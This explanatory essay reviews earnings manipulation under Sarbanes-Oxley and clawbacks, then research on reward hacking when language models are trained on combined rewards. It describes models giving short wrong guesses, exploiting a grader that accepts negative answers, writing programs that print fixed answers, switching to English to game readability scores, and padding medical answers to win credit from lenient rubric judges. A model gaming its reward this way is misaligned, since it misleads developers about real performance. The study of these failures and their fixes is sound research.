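Regulators usually target a particular kind of manipulation instead of changing the pay formula. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts. The act made manipulating accruals riskier, but it did little to stop companies from cutting research budgets to raise earnings, since executives can defend those cuts as ordinary business decisions.

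Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, investigated whether companies switched from one method to the other. A 2007 version by Cohen, Dey and Lys used 87,217 company-years of accounts from 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. To find manipulated accruals, they estimated what was normal for a company given its industry, sales growth, and property and equipment, and treated the difference as discretionary. They looked for three signs of real earnings management:

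- unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration
- unusually low operating cash flow for the level of sales, which can result from steep discounts or easy credit
- unusually high production costs, which can mean that a factory is making more than it needs to.

Overproduction raises earnings because accountants spread fixed factory costs over all the units made and deduct each unit's share only when it is sold. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 100,000 units a year. If it makes 100,000 units, each carries $100 of those costs, and the full $10 million is deducted from this year's earnings. If it makes 125,000, each carries $80, and only $8 million is deducted. Earnings rise by $2 million, even though the company has to pay to make and store 25,000 unsold units.

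Discretionary accruals grew from 1987, peaked around the scandals of 2000 and 2001, and fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it. Companies that had just met a benchmark, such as the analysts' forecast or last year's earnings, are the most likely to have managed their earnings, and they showed the same switch from accruals to real earnings management.

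Cohen, Dey and Lys could not say whether the Act itself caused the switch, because the publicity and prosecutions that followed the scandals came at about the same time. They also said the effect on overall earnings management was unclear.

Later work has made their conclusion less secure. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX*, supported many of the findings, but found that the trends depended on some research design choices and that substitution between the two methods was weaker after the Act. They caution against assuming that one method automatically replaces the other.

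### Choosing between the two methods

In a 2012 study, Amy Zang examined how managers trade off two ways of managing earnings: changing business decisions and adjusting accruals. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), summarizes Zang's work as showing that managers often change business decisions first. Timing helps explain this order, because a company has to cut this year's research before the year ends but can still change its bad-debt estimate in January, when it prepares the accounts.

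This timing means that a crackdown on accruals could increase total manipulation. Suppose that in October a manager expects to miss an earnings target by anything from zero to $10 million, with every amount equally likely. If he can use accruals, he can wait until January and add exactly what is missing, which is $5 million on average. If auditors would catch him, he has to act in October and cut research by the full $10 million to be sure of reaching the target. The crackdown doubles the average manipulation and moves all of it into research.

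Chan and colleagues also describe a theoretical model by Ewert and Wagenhofer (2005), in which stricter accounting rules have a similar effect for a different reason. Stricter rules lead investors to trust reported earnings more, so an extra dollar of earnings raises the share price by more. Boards may also give earnings more weight in executive pay. Both changes increase the reward for raising earnings by whatever methods remain.

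### Taking pay back after a misstatement

A *clawback* lets a board recover pay that an executive received because of misstated accounts. Chan and colleagues identified 444 companies outside finance that had adopted clawbacks by 2009, up from 19 in 2005. They matched 236 of these with companies that had not adopted clawbacks, based on characteristics such as size, profitability and board independence. They compared how earnings management changed in the two groups.

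Among companies whose discretionary accruals were raising earnings, these accruals fell by about 2% of total assets relative to the comparison group. Across all companies, discretionary accruals barely changed on average. Spending on research, advertising and administration fell by 2.4% of assets relative to the comparison group, and operating cash flow fell by 1.4%. There was no sign that overproduction increased.

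Chan and colleagues estimated total earnings management by adding the discretionary accruals to the shortfalls in spending and cash flow. This total rose by 2.6% of assets, but the increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.064) and weaker still after they accounted for differences in executive pay. Total earnings management may not have gone up, but they found no evidence that it went down. The switch occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and at those with many short-term investors, where managers are under the most pressure to meet earnings targets.

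Clawbacks look more effective if judged only by corrections to published accounts. Earlier studies found fewer corrections after companies adopted clawbacks, but executives can lose pay when accounts are corrected, so a clawback also gives them a reason not to admit errors. Chan and colleagues cite this objection from David Denis, who also noted that auditors may search less thoroughly for problems at companies with clawbacks.

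Matching companies on their published characteristics cannot rule out that a board adopted a clawback as part of wider changes, which might also include cutting wasteful spending. The companies in the study adopted clawbacks voluntarily, but American stock exchanges made them compulsory for listed companies in 2023. Compulsory clawbacks could have different effects because they also apply to companies whose boards did not want them.

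*Clawbacks and Earnings Management* presents a theoretical model in which a stronger clawback may make a manager switch from accruals to real earnings management. A stronger clawback may also lead to manipulation where a weak one would have led to none. A board might therefore make matters worse by making its clawback stricter, even if the weaker version had worked well.

### Why the substitute can cost more

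Suppose a manager wants to raise this year's earnings by $10 million. If he uses accruals, later earnings fall by the same amount, but the company's cash doesn't change. If he instead cancels $10 million of research that would have brought in $14 million in present value, shareholders lose $4 million for good.

A crackdown can therefore reduce manipulation and still leave shareholders worse off. If it eliminates the $10 million of accruals but leads to $5 million of similar research cuts, manipulated earnings fall by half, while the company loses $2 million of value it would otherwise have kept. Adding accruals and real earnings management together, as Chan and colleagues did, cannot detect this loss because a dollar of each adds the same amount to the total.

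Accrual manipulation also does harm. Investors who rely on inflated earnings pay too much for shares, a failing company can borrow money it will never repay, and executives may keep bonuses they did not earn. A rule that prevents another Enron could be worth having even if it leads companies to cut a good deal of research. Executives also have a reason to limit real earnings management, at least if they own shares and plan to stay, because they share in the harm it does to the company.

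Chan and colleagues did find signs that real earnings management raises current profits at the expense of later ones. Companies that increased it in the year they adopted a clawback at first had higher profitability and stock returns than other adopters, but the advantage disappeared within three years. Results fell back to their earlier level but not below it, so they do not show lasting damage. Company accounts may also not show the value of cancelled research, since they do not include the profits a product would have made if it had been developed.

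### What fell and what rose

The table lists what researchers observed after each change, or in companies that had made it. None of the researchers measured the total harm from manipulation.

| Intervention | What fell | What rose | Was total harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third bonuses at car dealerships (Gibbs and colleagues) | Not measured | Extra bonuses were larger when their measures encouraged cooperation and, less certainly, when they were harder to manipulate | No; the study measured bonuses, not gaming |
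| More complex pay for chief executives (Albuquerque and colleagues) | Later return on assets | Not measured | Partly; the study measured company performance but not gaming |
| ESG targets at large American companies (Badawi and Bartlett) | Not measured | No improvement in ESG ratings, though 76% of companies met all their ESG targets | No |
| ESG-linked pay in 21 countries (IESE) | Carbon emissions | No short-term financial gain | Partly; emissions and financial results, but not gaming |
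| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (Cohen, Dey and Lys) | Discretionary accruals | Real earnings management | No; the effect on the overall level was unclear |
| Voluntary clawbacks (Chan and colleagues) | Accruals that raised earnings | Cuts in research, advertising and administration; shortfalls in cash flow | No; the total amount of earnings management did not fall, but its cost to shareholders is unknown |

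## What happens when a language model is trained on a weighted sum of rewards?

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on two or three measures at once. Unlike most of the studies of companies, these experiments checked whether performance on the main task improved. The models usually learned the easiest measure first, and some stopped doing the main task.

### A higher score and fewer right answers

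In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Yuan and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 problems, with equal weights on correctness, format and length. A response earned the format point if it consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. It earned the full point for length if it had at most 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and no credit for length if it reached 3,000.

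In one run, correctness fell by about two thirds within five steps while the total reward rose, because the combined format and length rewards went from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon most of them were well formatted but wrong. It is hard for a model to recover from this because a GRPO group in which all eight responses are wrong provides no information about how to answer correctly.

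The table shows accuracy after training, averaged over three sets of new problems. The last column is for a method that changes the weights during training.

| Model | Before training | Fixed equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.9% | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 8.5% | 15.9% | 18.6% |

With fixed weights, the Qwen model lost a third of its accuracy. The loss was worst on AIME, a difficult American math competition, where accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. The DeepSeek model improved under the same weights, perhaps because it solved so few problems at the start that a shortcut could not lower its accuracy much. Each result comes from a single run, and AIME has only 30 different problems but counts for a third of the average. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average by about a point, so the DeepSeek model's gain from adaptive weights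 is small.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they rewarded models for answering questions correctly and for citing supporting sources. In one case, the retrieved passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model did not give the name. It wrote a fluent description of a government department and cited the right document.

In a third task, a separate model scored responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tended to rise together, and equal weights worked about as well as adaptive ones. Equal weights seem to work worst when a model can do well on one measure without improving on the others.

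### Why the easier measure wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem with a simple model. Given a single prompt, the policy chooses among three actions: two are useful and the third earns nothing. The primary reward (say, for correctness) and the auxiliary reward (say, for brevity) are each 0 or 1.

The *auxiliary-favouring* action is like a quick guess. It is always brief, and it is correct with probability $\eta$. The *primary-favouring* action is like a reasoned attempt. It is both correct and brief with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long, and correct with probability $\rho$.

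For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the two actions compare as follows:

| Action | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief | Equal-weight average | True value, if correctness counts 0.9 and brevity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring (guess) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Primary-favouring (reasoned attempt) | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The guess has the higher average score, although its true value is less than a quarter as high. The difference in score is

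$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta)(1-\rho) = 0.045$$

The guess always satisfies at least one measure. The reasoned attempt sometimes satisfies neither, because reasoning can fail.

Li and colleagues proved that a policy trained with GRPO eventually chooses the guess almost every time, even if it starts out choosing the reasoned attempt far more often. The theorem covers every *symmetric* rule, one that treats the two measures alike, provided that satisfying one measure earns more reward than satisfying neither, and satisfying both earns at least as much as satisfying one. It also requires $\eta$ and $\rho$ to be below 1. The proof uses the average update instead of random samples and assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each action freely.

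The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the reasoned attempt is no more likely than the guess to be both correct and brief. If reasoned attempts were brief 20% of the time instead of 10%, and correct as often as before, their average score would be 0.555, slightly above the guess's. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of the student, a second measure is much safer if honest work also raises it.

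### Why a small weight may not protect

Giving brevity less weight does not always solve the problem. In the example above, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the reasoned attempt score far higher on average, but GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, which can cancel the effect of a small weight.

Suppose that a group of eight responses contains no correct answers and two short ones. If brevity has a weight of 0.5, the short answers score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.217, so each short answer gets an advantage of

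$$\frac{0.5 - 0.125}{0.217} = 1.73$$

With a weight of 0.1, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. Each short answer gets (0.1 − 0.025)/0.0433, which is again 1.73. Any positive weight gives the same result, because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction.

The weight matters only if the group also contains a correct answer:

| Group of eight | Weights on correctness and brevity | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
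|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, two short | 0.5 and 0.5 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| None correct, two short | 0.9 and 0.1 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct, two others short | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct, two others short | 0.9 and 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.13 | −0.47 |

Groups without a correct answer are common when problems are hard. The smallest model that Li and colleagues trained answered about 7% of test problems correctly at the start. If every problem were equally hard for it, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one, and the share would be higher if some problems were harder than others.

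A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a small weight on brevity reinforces short answers only slightly. In the simple model, it favours the reasoned attempt whenever the weight on brevity is less than $\rho$ times the weight on correctness. Li and colleagues tested this variant on real models only with equal weights, and it also failed. It might work better with a small weight on the auxiliary reward.

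In other experiments, too, changing the weights had less effect than one might expect. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often its responses exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

Yuan and colleagues tried weighting correctness at 1.5 and format and length at 0.75 each. The Qwen model's accuracy was then 45.9%, higher than with equal weights but still ten percentage points lower than before training. With these weights, a wrong response that is short and well formatted scores 1.5, the same as a correct response that fails on both format and length.

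### Putting the measures on one scale

A measure's influence also depends on how much it varies between responses. Suppose two uncorrelated measures have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5. GRPO's advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second, so the first has little effect on training.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed normalizing each measure within the group before adding them up:

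$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ on measure $i$. In the example, both measures would have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

One experiment used ordinary GRPO to train a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one measure for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. Eventually it stopped using Japanese altogether and wrote simple English, which earned a nearly perfect readability score.

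The same thing happened with Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of the model's translations were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while normalizing each measure reduced it to 5.6%. But when the researchers instead added a large penalty for the wrong language to the readability measure, ordinary GRPO reduced it to 1.2%.

Repairing the faulty measure therefore prevented this failure better than rebalancing the formula did. It also removed most of the difference in translation quality between GRPO and MO-GRPO. When another language model compared the translations with those of the untrained model, it preferred the GRPO model's 33% of the time without the penalty and 71.5% with it. For MO-GRPO, the figures were 72% and 74%. Normalization is still useful before anyone has found the fault.

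Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, GDPO, which normalizes each measure within its group and then rescales the total across the whole batch of problems. GDPO preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two responses satisfies no measure, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other satisfies one measure or two. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 if the other satisfies two.

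In the mathematics training, both GRPO and GDPO brought the length score close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. The smallest model solved 29.8% of AIME problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its AIME responses that exceeded the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. That is a good trade for anyone who wants shorter answers, but all three models ended up at least slightly less accurate on AIME than before.

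Normalization does not help when a group has no correct answer. If all eight responses are wrong, they have the same correctness score, so correctness drops out of the sum and the two short guesses again get an advantage of 1.73 each. If one long response is correct, it gets +2.07 under MO-GRPO, but the two short guesses still get +1.35. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that giving every measure equal influence is unsuitable when one matters more than another, as with safety and style.

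### Six rules on the same problems

Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining correctness with a second measure. They trained two Qwen models for 500 steps on difficult mathematics problems. In one set of tests, the second measure rewarded responses of fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although the right answer was negative in only about 5% of problems.

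Besides weighted sums and per-measure normalization, they tested three other rules:

- The *minimum* rule pays only when a response satisfies both measures.
- The *Lagrangian constraint* adjusts the auxiliary weight during training, aiming for at least half of the responses to satisfy that measure.
- The *gating* rule gives credit for the auxiliary measure only when the answer is correct.

The table shows the share of new problems for which at least one of four responses was correct.

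| Training reward | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | **61.6%** |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
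| Per-measure normalization | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Gating | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

With equal weights and a reward for brevity, the models stopped reasoning and gave bare answers of about nine tokens. When asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, for example, the smaller model answered 1, but the right answer is 4. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every answer was negative.

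Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in only one of the four tests, which used the larger model and the reward for negative answers. With the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried five auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but in all five runs the model ended up giving almost entirely negative answers.

The minimum rule is surprising because it gives no reward for a wrong guess. But it also gives none for a long, correct solution, so a model that cannot yet reason briefly can learn only from lucky guesses.

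The Lagrangian runs show that a shortcut can be hard to undo. Once more than half of the responses satisfied the auxiliary measure, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training rewarded only correctness from then on, but the models never learned to solve the problems.

The brevity tests probably exaggerate the danger, because training capped responses at 512 tokens. The untrained models' responses averaged nearly that length, so the cap probably cut off many solutions before the answer. After training with equal weights, the larger model's bare guesses were right 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model's full responses. Guessing therefore improved both accuracy and brevity at first.

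Models with higher token limits did better. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and equal weights, the larger of two Llama models learned to reason briefly and answered between 55% and 62% of problems correctly, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. The smaller one still ended up guessing without reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 4,096 tokens answered 58% correctly, compared with 71% when trained on correctness alone.

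The reward for negative answers did more consistent damage. With equal weights, it left both Llama models with about 6% accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter model kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run before falling to 4%, so a shorter test would not have revealed the problem.

These auxiliary rewards are synthetic. Nobody would deliberately reward negative answers, although a faulty grader might do so by accident. The models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The larger models would find these problems much easier and so produce fewer groups with no correct answer, but they could face the same difficulty on harder problems.

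The programming experiments used a more natural auxiliary measure, whether a program ran in under 60 milliseconds. Trained with equal weights on speed and on passing all the tests, the smaller model solved 9.6% of problems in four attempts, compared with 32.5% when trained on correctness alone. Some of its programs printed a fixed answer without reading the input.

### Paying for the extra only when the answer is right

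Li and colleagues' gating formula for two measures is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R_P$ is the primary measure, $R_A$ is the auxiliary one, and $\lambda$ is the size of the auxiliary bonus relative to the basic payment for a correct answer. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns nothing, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a correct, short one earns 1. If all eight responses are wrong, they all score zero and the model doesn't learn to guess.

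Li and colleagues proved that in their simple model, gating leads GRPO to the reasoned attempt from any starting point, as long as such attempts sometimes succeed. In the brevity tests, gating shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with correctness-only training and kept most of the accuracy. The exact size of the bonus mattered little, as the smaller model answered 25% to 28% of problems correctly on a single attempt with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0.25 to 4.

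Gating with $\lambda = 1$ did lower single-attempt accuracy, from 31.0% to 28.2% for the smaller model and from 50.3% to 43.8% for the larger one. Short, wrong answers made up 39% of the smaller model's responses, compared with 7% after correctness-only training, even though they received no reward. The model seems to have learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then become brief on other problems too.

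Earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues had tested a gate that rewarded a response for staying within the length limit only if its answer was correct. Combined with GDPO, the gate raised their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, each reduction in the weight on length also led more responses to exceed the limit, as expected.

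Gating one reward does not keep a model from gaming the others. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward, then added an ungated reward for programs that ran without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on one test set, but the share of test cases passed did not improve on any of the four sets. The model had apparently learned to write programs that ran without errors but still gave wrong results. Under ordinary GRPO, the added reward raised the pass rate slightly on three of the four sets.

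Gating also depends on a reliable primary measure. Suppose the answer checker mistakenly accepts every negative number. With $\lambda = 1$, a long response with a negative guess would earn 0.5 and a short one would earn 1, so the gated reward would be higher for exploiting the fault in a short response.

To choose the primary measure, Li and colleagues first train the model on each measure separately for 300 steps. They then pick the measure that changes the model's behaviour least, because they expect a shortcut to make a model produce responses it would almost never have given before. They ended up choosing correctness every time. Training on brevity changed the smaller model's behaviour 12 times as much per token as training on correctness did, and rewarding negative answers changed it 23 times as much.

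This test can fail if a shortcut already resembles the model's normal behaviour. A model that already tends to flatter users might barely need to change to satisfy a measure that rewards flattery. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a measure matches the true objective. Some tasks, including many that developers score with rubrics, have no measure as reliable as a known answer.

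### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' adaptive method doesn't require anyone to choose a primary measure. It gives more weight to measures that are behind the others, vary a lot or have stopped improving. For each measure $i$, it multiplies three factors:

$$U_i = \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)}_{\text{behind the others}} \times \underbrace{\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\right)}_{\text{variable}} \times \underbrace{\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)}_{\text{not improving}}$$

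Here $\mu_i$ is the measure's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the measure's recent standard deviation, $\Delta_i$ is its latest change, and $\lambda$ controls how much variability matters. The function $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ keeps each factor positive. The method then rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

Suppose correctness averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.9, and these averages are steady. The weights become about 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 each for format and length under the settings that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics. A short, correctly formatted response with the wrong answer scores 0.27, while a correct one that fails on format and length scores 2.73.

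This explains the Qwen model's higher accuracy with adaptive weights, but the size of the gain depends on the training method. With GDPO, accuracy was 52.5% with fixed equal weights and 57.2% with adaptive ones. With PPO, an older method that compares each response with a predicted reward instead of with a group, it was 54.3% and 57.8%. Fixed weights lowered accuracy by 18 points under GRPO, but by less than five points under the other methods. Much of the lost accuracy in the original run came from combining equal weights with GRPO.

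Accuracy also depended on the settings, ranging from 54.5% to 60.7% when Yuan and colleagues varied them one at a time. Every setting did much better than fixed weights under GRPO, but the worst left the model slightly less accurate than it was before training.

The method does not distinguish between a measure that is behind because the model neglects it and one that is behind because it is hard to satisfy. In the mathematics problems, the neglected measure was also the important one. If a designer added a minor stylistic rule that the model could rarely follow, the method would move weight towards that rule. Designers can set a lasting preference for some measures, but then they still have to judge how important the measures are.

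### Penalties for known tricks

A composite formula can also target specific kinds of gaming. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice medical exam questions. The models were supposed to reason inside a marked block and then choose an answer, but sometimes they put the answer in the block without reasoning, or wrote their reasoning outside it.

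The new reward was

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{correct}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

The first penalty, $P_{\text{answer}}$, applied when the text in the reasoning block closely resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second applied when too much text came before the block.

The Qwen model's rate of these two tricks was 23% after comparable training without the penalties and 5% with them. Accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. On a different set of health questions, the rate fell from 45% to 20% and accuracy did not change.

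The Llama model's results were weaker. On questions like those in training, the rate fell from 11% to 6%, but it had been 3% before any training. On the other set, the rate rose from 32% to 36%, while accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Each test used only 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for the Qwen model, but Bin Tarek and Beheshti counted the tricks with the same detectors they used for the penalties. A model could satisfy both detectors by filling the block with irrelevant medical facts, which would lower the measured rate without improving the reasoning. People preferred the penalized Llama model's responses to the untrained model's, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. To rule out redirection, someone would have to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover.

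### Gaming the score or obeying it

When a designer gives brevity and correctness equal weight and the model produces brief, wrong answers, the model has arguably optimized the formula as written. Yuan and colleagues' results partly support this view. The Qwen model scored 75.4 on the equal-weight average of correctness, format and length when trained with fixed weights, and 66.8 with adaptive ones. Fixed weights therefore produced the better model if the designer valued the three measures equally.

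Li and colleagues make the same point in their definition of hacking. Suppose the designer's true weights are $w_P$ on correctness and $w_A$ on brevity, with $w_P$ larger. In their model, settling on the guess counts as hacking only if

$$\rho\,w_P > w_A$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the comparison is 0.81 to 0.1, so the guess is a hack. If the designer's true weights were 0.52 and 0.48, the comparison would be 0.468 to 0.48, and the guess would be the better response.

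Hardly anyone who trains a model on mathematics values brevity that much, so the short guesses count as specification gaming. But the model need not have intended anything. The mistake was in the reward weights, and the training update had no information about the purpose beyond the score.

But bad weights do not explain every failure. Under the minimum rule, the score is the share of responses that are both correct and short. Li and colleagues' larger model scored 20.5% when trained on this rule and 33.2% when trained with gating. Training on the minimum rule thus led to a lower score under that same rule, so the model was neither successfully gaming the rule nor following it. It was stuck in a behavior that earned a little reward and that small changes did not improve.

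Better weights can fix a formula that rewards the wrong thing, but they may not help a model that is already stuck. In the Lagrangian runs, the reasoning did not return even after hundreds of further steps in which the weight on the auxiliary measure was zero and only correctness was rewarded.

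## Do more criteria or more judges close the gaps in a reward?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody can write such a check for medical advice, so developers often have a judge score each response against a rubric. This reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be poor in a way that none of them covers. A better judge, or several judges, can help with the first problem, but the second requires a better rubric.

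### How often a judge gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. Each training prompt had its own rubric, in which criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if it finds that the criterion holds and to 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

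Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response earns points by avoiding those faults. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the reward was the credited share of the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first and last, the reward is 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using about 12,500 medical prompts in one pair of runs and 19,800 science prompts in another. The runs in each pair differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in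 science. Most of the weak judge's errors were in giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $N$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts.

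| Field | Weak judge, from first to last measurement | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved. This was also true in medical runs using larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the undeserved share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

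The panel's scores show that the answers stopped improving and then got slightly worse, so the rate didn't rise only because real improvements ran out and left mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores kept most of their gain to the end.

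In about a third of the 53,447 mistaken credits, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three. In another third, it credited something the response only implied, or a claim without the reason or qualification the criterion required. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about one-seventh as many as the weak judge.

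The strong judge may be better than its exploitation rates suggest. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So when the panel rejects something the strong judge credited, the panel may be wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. Stopping when the gap is smallest avoids the late decline, but the model keeps any bad habits it has already learned.

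### Better by the rubric and worse without it

The second problem appeared even with the strong judge. The three panel models compared answers from the original and trained medical models, both with and without the rubric. Excluding ties, the majority preferred the trained model on 373 of 432 prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 355 without it.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

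| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training had nearly tripled the length of the answers, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Part of the reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

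The model gained about 13 points out of 100 on inclusion. Failing every criterion about errors and unwanted content would have lost it only 4.4 points, so those criteria carried far too little weight to deter padding.

This is redirection because training replaced faults that the rubric penalized heavily with faults that it hardly penalized. The original model's answers left things out, while the trained model's answers were more complete but bloated and less accurate. The new faults outweighed the old ones in the panel's overall rating.

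Replacing the weak judge with the strong one, however, reduced the total damage, though it still left the models worse than before training. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Answers also lengthened less with the strong judge.

The size of that decline depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. They told the judges without a rubric to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the rubrics encouraged. No people rated the pairs. The trained model's answers also contained more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed as it met more of the inclusion criteria.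 The longer answers seem to have had more errors mostly because they made more claims.

Giving faults more weight might solve the problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model that way. They point out that the decline was milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics give faults 22.5% of the weight. But the model they tested there was trained on the other rubrics, so HealthBench's weights cannot have affected what it wrote. Listing what an answer should contain is also much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

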